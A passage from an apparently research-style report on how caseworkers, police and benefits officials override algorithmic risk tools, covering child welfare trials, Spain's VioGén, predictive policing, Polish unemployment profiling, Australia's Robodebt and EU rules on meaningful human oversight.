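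The recordings were part of a larger trial in Douglas County by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. According to the transcript study, workers in that trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases when they had a score. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became a little shorter, but that the trial was too small to detect effects on children, partly because COVID disrupted it. The trial also assigned the tool to teams by the day, so if a family was reported twice, workers might see a score for only one of the reports.

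### Northampton County: decisions that followed the score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to that group. Little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

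This is evidence that following a score more closely can sometimes help. But later reports are a less convincing measure of harm than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting, so more placements could reduce reports even if some were unnecessary. Allegheny County explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped later reports as an outcome for its own model because a high score for that outcome could point to something less serious than abuse or neglect. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no clear change in later reports even though injuries fell.

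### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. They report modest effects that faded with time. Teams that could see scores investigated fewer low-risk families but did not investigate more high-risk ones.

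The design is weaker than it first appears. The researchers had about 130,000 records, each covering one child on one report, but their main estimates use only 6,845. They planned to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but could not because, as they acknowledge, the time records from before the launch were too unreliable to separate mornings from afternoons.

The difference matters because morning and afternoon meetings handled different mixes of cases. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same. Nobody can tell how much of that gap existed before the launch. In the fullest version of the main analysis, tool use was associated with an investigation rate about 9 percentage points lower for low-risk reports, but the estimate is imprecise. New reports within two years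 were 3 percentage points less common when teams used the tool in one comparison, but 5 points more common in another.

There is more convincing evidence that the way a score is displayed can affect whether a family is investigated. The tool gave each score a coloured label, from very low to very high risk. Haim and Vaithianathan compared families just below and just above each boundary between labels, whose predicted risks were nearly the same. Investigations increased where the label changed from an orange "high" to a red "very high", but most of the other boundaries made no difference. This fits the Douglas County transcripts, in which workers paid attention mainly to extreme scores. It also means that some families were investigated because of where the designers set that boundary.

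The effects faded even though teams looked up the score more often over time. The researchers suggest that workers may have learned from the tool or learned to disregard it. These explanations have opposite implications, and the data cannot distinguish them. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the tool in the Colorado trial, so she has a professional interest in such tools, although this study's modest findings do little to promote them.

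### Why the results differ

The studies come from four different counties. Grimon and Mills state that the Douglas County trial took place in a different agency from theirs. The county in the morning-and-afternoon study launched its tool in December 2021, when their trial had been running for over a year. About 17 percent of the children reported there were Black, compared with less than 4 percent in their county. But the three western tools all use the same statistical method to predict removal within two years, and none takes account of the current allegation.

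| Study | When workers saw the score | What changed in decisions | What happened to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Before the team's final discussion | Better choices among families with similar scores | Fewer injury admissions |
| Wildeman | After an initial discussion | Two decisions changed | Not measured |
| Baron and colleagues | Alongside the case records | More placements and services at the highest risk | Fewer later reports |
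| Haim and Vaithianathan | In morning meetings only | Fewer low-risk investigations, fading over time | Conflicting results |

The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the Colorado trial and Douglas County. In the trial, a worker read out the score after the team had heard the allegation but before it decided, so the score could influence what people asked next. In Douglas County, workers had usually made up their minds before they saw the score, so they tended to explain away a surprising one. The trial county had also trained its workers on cases where the score and the allegation did not match, while some workers in Douglas County did not know which records the tool used.

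The studies could also differ less than they seem to. The Colorado effect is small, and researchers detected it only by linking thousands of children to hospital records. Someone reading transcripts of the Colorado meetings might also have found very few changed decisions. The effect may fade in Colorado too. Grimon and Mills found similar benefits for children who entered during the first three quarters of their trial and none for those who entered in the last quarter, but this last group had little time to accumulate hospital visits.

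Northampton also differs in that its supervisors were deciding how closely to examine a case and what help to provide. A long history of trouble may be a good reason to offer a family more support even when the latest allegation is too minor to justify an investigation.

A further trial could test the timing explanation directly. Every team would record a provisional decision and its reasons. Some teams would see the score before doing so, some afterwards and some not at all. Researchers would use the provisional decisions to identify which cases the score changed, and the children's later hospital records to check whether those changes helped.

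### What a trial of deference would need

None of these studies tests a model that defers, because in every county the tool gave the same score regardless of what the workers knew. The Colorado control group went without a score, but its families were chosen at random, so the trial shows only the average value of having a score.

The county in the Colorado trial did make one choice that serves a similar purpose. It agreed to a model with relatively few kinds of input and made sure workers knew that the current allegation was not among them. Grimon and Mills think this may have helped by making clear what workers could contribute. They also suggest that leaving some information out of a model could improve the decisions people make with it. Their trial cannot confirm this, because every team that saw scores used the same model.

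To test deference, a trial would need to compare that fixed score with a tool that responds differently depending on the case. In one group, workers would always see the score. In a second, the tool would withhold the score or ask a question when the current facts seemed likely to change the decision. In a third, the tool would need to withhold the score equally often but at random, so that the trial could show whether any benefit came just from showing fewer scores.

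## How often do police depart from their risk tools, and with what results?

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence. It rates the risk that a particular man will attack a particular woman again. Officers may raise the rating but not lower it, whereas child welfare screeners can go above or below a score. Raising a VioGén level changes an entry in a database, so these overrides can be counted. Other police tools predict where crime will occur and leave officers to decide whether to go there, and an officer who skips a predicted street usually leaves no record of the choice.

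### How VioGén sets a level

VioGén began in July 2007 and covers most of Spain, but not Catalonia or the Basque Country, which have their own police forces. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes how it works. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer goes through an online form with her. The questions cover earlier assaults, the man's jealousy or drug use, and her vulnerability, for example if she is pregnant or depends on him for money. A formula weights each answer and turns the total into a risk level. The Interior Ministry has not published the weights. In 2019 it added a second calculation, based on past killings, that can raise the level automatically.

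The risk level determines the minimum protection, from occasional checks to a guard on the woman's home. A 2017 study by the tool's own developers found an AUC between 0.66 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance.

*Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), an order from the Interior Ministry's security department, currently allows an officer to raise the risk level if the victim's protection requires it, based on signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. This comes close to a legal definition of private information. An officer who raised the level because the man was jealous would count the same fact twice, since jealousy is already on the form.

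The order does not let officers lower the risk level, so even a strongly reassuring fact cannot change the first assessment. That makes sense if a missed attack is far worse than unneeded protection. It also prevents an officer who is too tolerant of risk from ending protection the ministry would want. But extra protection for one woman uses time that officers could spend on others, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Reassuring facts can count later, when officers reassess the case with a second form. For cases at medium risk or above, they must do this within 15 days.

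### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2014 study found officers using Spain's VioGén system kept its automatic result in 95 percent of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, attributes the figure to the researcher Zurita Bayona, but others, including Sanz Gallardo in *AI that suggests solutions* (2026), have since credited it to the audit itself. Spanish officials also gave the New York Times a figure of about 95 percent for a 2024 investigation, republished by The Star, but the article does not explain how they arrived at it. The only study behind the best-known figure on VioGén overrides is therefore twelve years old, and the ministry has replaced the form and the rules more than once since.

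Officers accept 95 percent of the tool's risk levels. Sanz Gallardo argues that they treat the level as a starting point and rarely question it, particularly when they are busy. That may be true, but the rate would also be this high if officers seldom learned anything important that the form left out.

The figure probably understates officers' influence. They fill in the form themselves, so an officer who is worried about a woman can answer "yes" to a borderline question and raise her risk level without overriding the tool. The current rules also let officers add protective measures beyond the minimum for a level, so they can act on information the tool lacks without changing the level.

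No published study appears to have followed up the cases in which officers changed the risk level, though the data should exist. Police had carried out more than 7.1 million VioGén assessments by January 2025. If officers changed the result in 5 percent of them, they made over 350,000 overrides.

The closest available evidence is the rate of repeat harm. According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. That left plenty of room for officers to correct the ratings. The figures do not show whether officers could have identified these women in advance, and they leave out unreported harm.

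A follow-up study would face the same difficulty as the probation studies, since extra protection can change the outcome. Suppose 14 percent of the women whom officers moved from low to medium risk reported new violence, the same as among the women who stayed at low risk. The officers might have chosen at random and the extra protection achieved nothing, or they might have correctly picked out women with a 28 percent risk and the protection halved that risk. Where women see whichever officer is on duty, researchers could instead compare all the women seen by officers who often raise risk levels with all those seen by officers who rarely do, much as the bail study compared judges. Less repeat violence in the first group would suggest that the extra overrides helped.

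### What officers knew before three killings

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer entered answers to 35 questions into VioGén, the risk tool, which rated her at low risk. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released after a night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

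It is not clear that the officer knew anything that would have justified an override. The police have not released the victim's completed form, but another police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble. The Star reports that the police appear to have interviewed none of them, so the officer may not have known what they had heard and seen.

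Within days of the assessment, Hemid obtained a restraining order, but family and friends said that her husband moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because her risk score was low, although the score was by then out of date.

The case of Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, is a better example of a fact the form did not take into account. In February 2018 she reported her husband's threats to the police. She had recorded him saying that they would all end up dead, and she said he had slapped one of their two daughters. VioGén rated her at low risk. A judge refused to stop the father from seeing the children, partly because of that rating, and seven months later he killed both girls. The form assessed the danger to the mother, and the ministry did not add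 a warning for cases in which children may be at risk until 2019.

In a third case, officers may have wrongly lowered the risk level. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) writes that VioGén rated a woman at low risk, and that officers of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, then recorded "no risk observed" without making further inquiries. A judge refused her a protection order, and her husband later killed her. The details match the case of Stefany González Escarraman, who died near Seville in 2016, although The Star reports that VioGén itself gave the lowest rating. In September 2020 a national court held the state liable. Magro Servet (2021) explains in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* that the court accepted that a police rating does not bind a judge, but found that the officers' duty to protect her went beyond completing the formalities.

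If del Pozo Pérez is right, this is a rare override with a known outcome. The outcome is known only because the case ended in a killing and a lawsuit. When an officer raises a risk level and no attack follows, there is no court case to describe it.

The New York Times found VioGén levels for 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them (56 percent) had been at the two lowest levels, negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed after an assessment, including those whose levels the ministry would not disclose.) In 2024, 83 percent of all active cases were at those two levels. By a rough calculation, the women at higher levels were killed at nearly four times the rate of the others, even though they received more protection. The tool does distinguish between more and less dangerous cases, but most of the killings happen at the lowest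 levels because most women are at those levels.

Killings are too rare to be a useful test of individual overrides. About one woman in 3,300 was killed after a VioGén assessment between 2007 and 2024. An officer could have excellent judgement and never see a case where raising the risk level prevented a death.

### What the 2025 overhaul changed

The Spanish government announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the new version can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, officers must enter more information, agencies can share information more easily, and some victims receive a personal protection plan. The software had been running since October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), and the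 new police rules took effect in mid-2025.

The rules address some of the failures in the Hemid case. They direct officers to check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and the man himself, and to mark as few questions as possible "don't know". Officers have up to 72 hours to redo the form before the final version goes to the judge. These steps should add some private information to the form, where the formula can use it. The formula does not learn from new cases.

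The clause on raising a level does not require a written reason. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* had recommended that officers add a justification to every score as a second professional opinion. These justifications would also have helped researchers learn which kinds of facts lead to good overrides.

The lowest level still contains about the same share of women as it did shortly before the overhaul, when around 85 percent of active cases were rated as facing little risk. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reports that 84 percent of the 106,992 active cases were at low risk on 31 October 2026, while 20 women were at extreme risk. By late November, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year. Thirteen of them had previously reported violence, and eight had restraining orders in force. The official figures count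 cases by level but do not separate the levels that the formula set from those that an officer raised.

### Officers' grades in Greater Manchester

British police have traditionally relied more on officers' judgement. With DASH, a checklist for domestic abuse, an officer asks the victim a set of questions and then grades the risk as standard, medium or high. Officers choose the grade without a formula, so researchers can compare their judgement with a model's predictions.

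In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (2021), Grogger, Gupta and colleagues found that Greater Manchester Police officers' risk grades were less accurate than a simple rule that used only the overall rate of repeat violence. This comparison makes the officers look worse than they were, because repeat violence is uncommon and a rule that never predicts an uncommon outcome is usually right, as in Allegheny.

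A statistical model that used the answers to the same questionnaire predicted attacks better than the officers did, provided that a missed attack counted as worse than a false alarm. A model that used two years of criminal history did better still, and adding the questionnaire answers improved it very little. The officers had met the victims and could have known things that neither model included, but on average this did not improve their grades enough to match the models.

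The officers graded these cases without seeing a model's prediction, so their grades were not overrides. Officers who grade poorly on average might still recognise the few cases in which a model is badly wrong. Any protection that followed a high grade would also make the comparison less reliable. Grogger and colleagues suggest using criminal histories to decide which calls are most urgent, and then a more sensitive questionnaire to find the false alarms among them. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, has since developed DARA, a new form for frontline officers, to replace DASH.

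### When the tool predicts places

A place-based tool uses past crime records to list small areas to patrol on each shift. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, marked boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) square, and officers were supposed to patrol them when they had time. An officer might skip a box because she knew it was quiet, because an emergency call came in, or because she never looked at the list. The vehicle's location data would be the same in each case. Departments seldom record the reason, so nobody can count how often officers skipped a box because they disagreed with the tool.

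The limited evidence suggests that police used the predictions inconsistently. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood found that commanders in Shreveport, Louisiana, differed in how they acted on the predictions, and that property crime did not fall significantly in the trial. In Plainfield, New Jersey, a police captain told the news organisation The Markup that his department had hardly used Geolitica, if at all, and had dropped it.

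In 2023, The Markup analysed 23,631 predictions from 2018 for places in Plainfield that the police had not patrolled. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, a hit rate below half a percent. This is strong evidence that the predictions were of little use. It is not evidence about the officers' judgement, because the hit rate would have been the same whether or not they had good reasons for ignoring the predictions.

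Even a complete record of which boxes officers patrolled can mislead, because patrols can prevent the crimes the tool predicted. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 predicted boxes would have a crime if nobody patrolled them. An officer who knows the streets visits 500 boxes, including 15 of those 20, and her presence prevents 10 of the crimes. Five crimes will be recorded in the boxes she visited and five in those she skipped, so she will appear to have chosen at random. The tool's recorded hit rate will be 1 percent, although 2 percent of its predictions would have been correct without patrols.

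Patrols can also increase recorded crime, because officers find offences that nobody would have reported. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. Residents of each district report 30 offences a month, and each hour of patrol uncovers one more. If the police spend 20 hours in the first district and 10 in the second, they will record 50 offences in the first and 40 in the second. A tool that learns from these records may then assign all 30 hours to the first district. The next month's totals will be 60 and 30, so the first district will appear to have twice as much crime. Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) how this process can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

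An officer's choice of where to patrol will appear correct whether or not she follows the tool. If she patrols the district it recommends, she will find offences that seem to confirm the prediction, but she would also find offences in another district and seem to have known better than the tool. Burglaries and car thefts are less affected, since victims usually report them whether or not a patrol is nearby.

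*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared an algorithm with police crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm's map boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. In Los Angeles, officers were randomly given one set of boxes or the other each day, and patrols reduced crime only when they used the algorithm's. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm. Los Angeles stopped using the product in 2020, and the company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

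Those analysts worked from maps and intelligence reports, not from what a patrol officer had seen the night before. To test officers' firsthand knowledge, a department could ask them at the start of each shift which boxes they would skip and why, then randomly choose some of those boxes to patrol anyway. Later reports from victims in the unpatrolled boxes would show how often the officers were right to skip them.

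## How often do benefits officials overrule the system, and what stops them?

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". Staff could change the computed profile but hardly ever did. In 2015 the labour ministry put the share of changed profiles at 0.58 percent, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Another count is higher but still below 4 percent. VioGén, a tool used by Spanish police, has a 95 percent acceptance rate, which implies more frequent overrides than the ministry's figure.

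Yet 49.3 percent of the job centres' counsellors had changed at least one profile. This is compatible with the 0.58 percent rate because counsellors had 234 clients on average in 2014, so that rate means only one or two changes per caseload.

The profile affected which programmes a client could use. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of training, subsidised jobs and other programmes. People in the third profile, about a third of all unemployed people, could use almost none of them.

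The interview had 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, such as the person's age, education and time out of work. A counsellor asked the rest and chose from preset answers that the client could not see. The software gave each answer points and combined them into two totals, for "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness". Internal ministry documents show that the developers adjusted the formula to put about 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others. The developers did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work.

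Overrides of the Polish tool are even harder to judge than those in child welfare. Allegheny's score predicts an event that researchers can look up later, but the Polish tool did not predict any outcome, so researchers cannot check whether its profile or the counsellor's was more accurate.

### Four kinds of obstacle

Research on human oversight has mostly looked for mental causes of deference, such as automation bias. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) instead examines the circumstances of officials using the Polish tool. It identifies four types of factor that affect whether they challenge a result: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Sztandar-Sztanderska's earlier fieldwork with Marianna Zieleńska provides examples of each.

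The ministry had promoted the tool as an objective replacement for officials' subjective judgement. The ministry's handbook allowed counsellors to change a profile when a client's attitude did not match their answers, which encouraged counsellors to act more on suspicion than on knowledge of what the client needed. Clients had no right to appeal against a profile, so officials had one less reason to review it.

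Counsellors had little time to question a client's profile. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. Many took place in shared offices, where a client might not want to mention an illness or a debt. Correcting a profile from the third to the second could also create work, because counsellors met some clients in the second every week and some in the third only twice a year.

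Some staff treated the computer's decision as final, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that it was "a big plus" not to have to take care of people in the third profile. Staff in her office believed that most of these people had registered only to get free health insurance, so they had little reason to question the profile.

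The system discouraged changes by requiring the counsellor to type a justification for each one and showing her a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes. The ministry could inspect them.

Having to give written reasons probably doesn't explain such a low rate by itself. US federal probation officers also had to give them for discretionary overrides, yet about a tenth of their cases ended in an override of some kind. Besides having to write reasons, Polish officials had five-minute interviews and worked under a ministry that distrusted their judgement.

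Staff kept quiet despite their doubts about the tool. GISWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly.

### Changing the answers instead

Like the officers who fill in VioGén's form, a counsellor could also influence the result through the answers she entered. One question asked what made it difficult for the client to take up work. Clients often mentioned homelessness and criminal records, but neither was among the 22 possible answers.

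Counsellors told the researchers how they dealt with homeless clients. Some ticked the nearest answer. One chose "too much competition" if the problem was only that employers wanted a registered address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was hygiene. Others asked more questions until they found a related difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health. Another approach was to make sure the client ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

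Counsellors had similar freedom when a client's answer was conditional. A client might be willing to commute three hours a day, but only for a good wage. The counsellor had to decide in a few seconds whether that counted as willingness to commute.

These choices let some private information affect the result but keep it out of the records. Suppose that in 1,000 interviews counsellors openly change six profiles and select answers to produce the profile they want in another 60. The ministry's records will show 99.4 percent agreement with the tool, although counsellors determined the result in 66 cases. The files will also give a false reason for each of those 60 clients' difficulties. A later official who reads "too much competition" cannot tell that the client had nowhere to live, and a model trained on the files would learn from the false reasons.

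An open override at least leaves a reason someone can check. The ministry made open overrides laborious and conspicuous, which gave its staff a motive to make changes it couldn't see.

### Robodebt and the missing phone call

Polish officials had too little time to ask questions, while under Australia's Robodebt scheme the government largely stopped asking them. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*.

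People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared those reports with annual earnings in tax records. It then relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period, whether or not the person earned them evenly.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing in the second. She claims benefits only while out of work and truthfully reports no income. Her earnings for the year are 13 × 2,000 = 26,000 dollars. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the calculation assigns her 1,000 dollars of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

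To see what that does to her benefits, suppose they are 500 dollars a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100. (The real rules were more complicated.) An income of 1,000 dollars would reduce each payment by 450 dollars, so she appears to owe

13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars

although she received exactly what she was entitled to. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but she claimed nothing then, so that error does not reduce the debt.

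Someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits in the second half of the year would have the same annual total. The tax record would look the same in both cases, but one phone call to her former employer could establish which was true.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers dealt with the recipient, examined the file and used legal powers to get information from employers, according to official report text that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. Under the scheme, the department treated the tax data as the main evidence and left recipients to disprove it. Those who failed faced a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme covered overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11, so some people would have needed payslips about five years old.

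People with irregular earnings were the most exposed. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the official inquiry, points to students in particular. Their work follows the academic year, which does not match the tax year.

That inquiry, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its central finding was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission treated the removal of people from the process as a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making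 review body* quotes the Commission's description of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

Putting an official back in the process would not have been enough. She would have approved the debt if she had only checked that 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000. She would have needed the time and authority to contact the employer, and permission to drop the case when the answer contradicted the calculation. Even then, she could have corrected only the files she saw, and the department would have kept applying an unlawful method to the rest.

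One recommendation by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would directly protect what caseworkers know and the data do not show. Staff can mark a file to show that someone is vulnerable. The Commission recommended that the agency stop these markers from expiring automatically, and remove one only when the recipient, or evidence about the recipient, confirmed that the vulnerability had ended. The political consequences of the scheme continued after it ended. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on its investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

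### Software that checks the official's draft

Robodebt wrongly treated a mismatch between two income records as conclusive, rather than as a good reason to inquire further. The US Social Security Administration gives software a more limited role in deciding disability claims. Its Insight program analyses the text of a decision and flags possible errors, such as findings that contradict each other. An adjudicator then decides whether the problem is real and how to correct it.

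This arrangement leaves the judgement with someone who has read the claimant's file. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the adjudicator's time, whereas a false Robodebt calculation could cost a recipient thousands of dollars. But checking a draft for errors can't reveal a fact missing from the file. If a claimant never mentioned that she had stopped taking her medicine because she could not afford it, the decision may be wrong even if it is consistent.

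A fair test of such software would randomly assign it to some adjudicators and compare how often appeal bodies sent back their decisions with how often they sent back those of adjudicators without it. Counting the flags that adjudicators accept would not be enough, since accepting a flag may be easier than disputing it.

### Using a limited number of exceptions

Some offices can make only a few exceptions, because places are scarce or managers object to frequent ones. Pokharel and colleagues built a homelessness model that compares the value of using each override now with the value of saving it for later. They also work out what determines how patient an official should be.

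If a counsellor has one exception left and two clients still to see, her expected gain from saving it for the second is the average over all clients, including those an exception would not help. In one office, 50 of every 100 clients would gain 10 points of welfare from an exception and the other 50 would gain nothing. The average is 5, so she should use the exception on the first client if that client would gain at all.

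In another office, 49 of every 100 clients would gain 2 points, one would gain 402 and 50 would gain nothing. The average gain is again 5, and the same number of clients would benefit as in the first office. But here she should turn down a gain of 2 and wait, because one rare case accounts for about 80% of the total gain.

Multiplying every gain by 1,000 would not change her decision in either office, because the value of waiting would rise in the same proportion. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of cases and exceptions, assuming that cases arrive independently. The decision depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. Officials should save their exceptions when rare cases bring enormous gains, and use them early when gains are all of similar size.

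A very low rate of exceptions can therefore be sensible. In one of the researchers' most extreme examples, with two cases and only one exception allowed, the best policy uses it on the first case only about 0.6 percent of the time. The Polish rate is similar, but counsellors there were probably not saving exceptions for later cases. The fieldwork describes scrutiny and heavy workloads, but no quota on exceptions.

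The evidence from St. Louis is also indirect, because the caseworkers were not rejecting a system's recommendations. The records date from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed homeless households using their own judgement. Pokharel and colleagues inferred a standard rule by fitting a short decision tree to those placements, then counted departures from it as overrides. The shifts towards newly free housing still suggest that scarcity affected the caseworkers' decisions.

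The model also assumes that the official knows exactly how much each client would gain. Benefits officials can usually only guess, so they should compare the expected gain with the value of waiting. An agency that caps exceptions should expect to lose some good ones, because two clients with equally strong cases may arrive on a day when only one exception remains.

### What European law requires

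Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. To stay outside the article, a benefits agency must show that a person takes a real part in the decision. National law can authorise solely automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

Under European guidance, an agency cannot get around the article by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The Dutch data protection authority quotes both phrases in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) but adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

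The Polish case shows why a definition is difficult, because a low override rate alone does not prove that review was a formality. The review looks weak because the low rate came alongside four-minute interviews, a warning about changes and widespread doubts among staff. Profiling ended on other grounds. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the ministry had specified the personal data it would use in a regulation, when the constitution required a statute, and the government dropped profiling in 2019.

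Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties but gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start date to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

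The Act might not have covered Poland's points formula or Australia's averaging, even if both had been used in Europe after it took effect. Both systems only carried out rules written entirely by people, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include such systems. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any sort.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined why human oversight often falls short. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* lists assumptions that agencies make about people and automated systems and explains why those assumptions are unsafe, but it does not interpret the law.

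A system will not necessarily hand over control when a case is unusual. It may register high uncertainty and carry on because nobody built a way for it to stop. Robodebt began with a conflict between income records and declared income. The EDPS's example of better design is a welfare system that alerts an official to such a conflict and transfers the case to her if necessary.

An official with the formal power to override a system may not feel able to use it. She may worry about the consequences if the system later turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge a complex calculation. This fits the case of the Polish counsellors, whose software recorded each disagreement under their names but did not require them to explain when they agreed.

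The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, though agencies assume that a decision is not automated if a person makes it in the end. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises agencies to design oversight as if the system were operating alone.

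The EDPS has since published a human intervention checklist for EU institutions. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it to other organisations for assessing whether their oversight can work in practice.

### Does human review excuse bad tools?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for such oversight. Most of the research it reviews suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the requirement can then do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because an official will check it, and blame the official when the tool causes harm.

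Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval.

*Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub on AI in American public benefits, advises agencies not to use AI where it is unsuitable, and says that even suitable uses need oversight by people with actual power to intervene. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous, rigorous testing of whether human control works, and warns that untested oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

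Green's objection is strongest against a tool that is wrong for everyone. A public review might have exposed Robodebt's missing legal basis before the first letter went out, which no official working through individual files could have done. The objection is weaker where officials know things about a particular person, because no review before launch could reveal that a certain client in Poland was sleeping in a shelter. The Allegheny screeners investigated more often when a software fault had made a score too low, which is evidence that people can sometimes catch a tool's errors, despite Green's doubts.

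An agency could test whether oversight works before a tool affects any real claim. It could give officials 200 practice cases, half with a correct result and half with a result that is wrong because the tool lacked a fact. It would have to keep the usual four or five minutes per case and the usual on-screen warnings, so that the test reflects working conditions as well as the officials' own judgment. If officials changed 30 of the wrong results and 25 of the correct ones, they would barely be telling them apart. If they changed the same 30 but only two of the correct ones, they would be catching real mistakes, though still missing 70 percent of them.

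## Can a model detect that a caseworker knows something it does not?

An override depends on a person noticing that the tool has missed something. If the tool could detect the gap itself, it could withhold its score or hand over the decision. The model's confidence is a poor guide to what a caseworker knows, even though it is the obvious signal to use.

### Confidence and unusual cases

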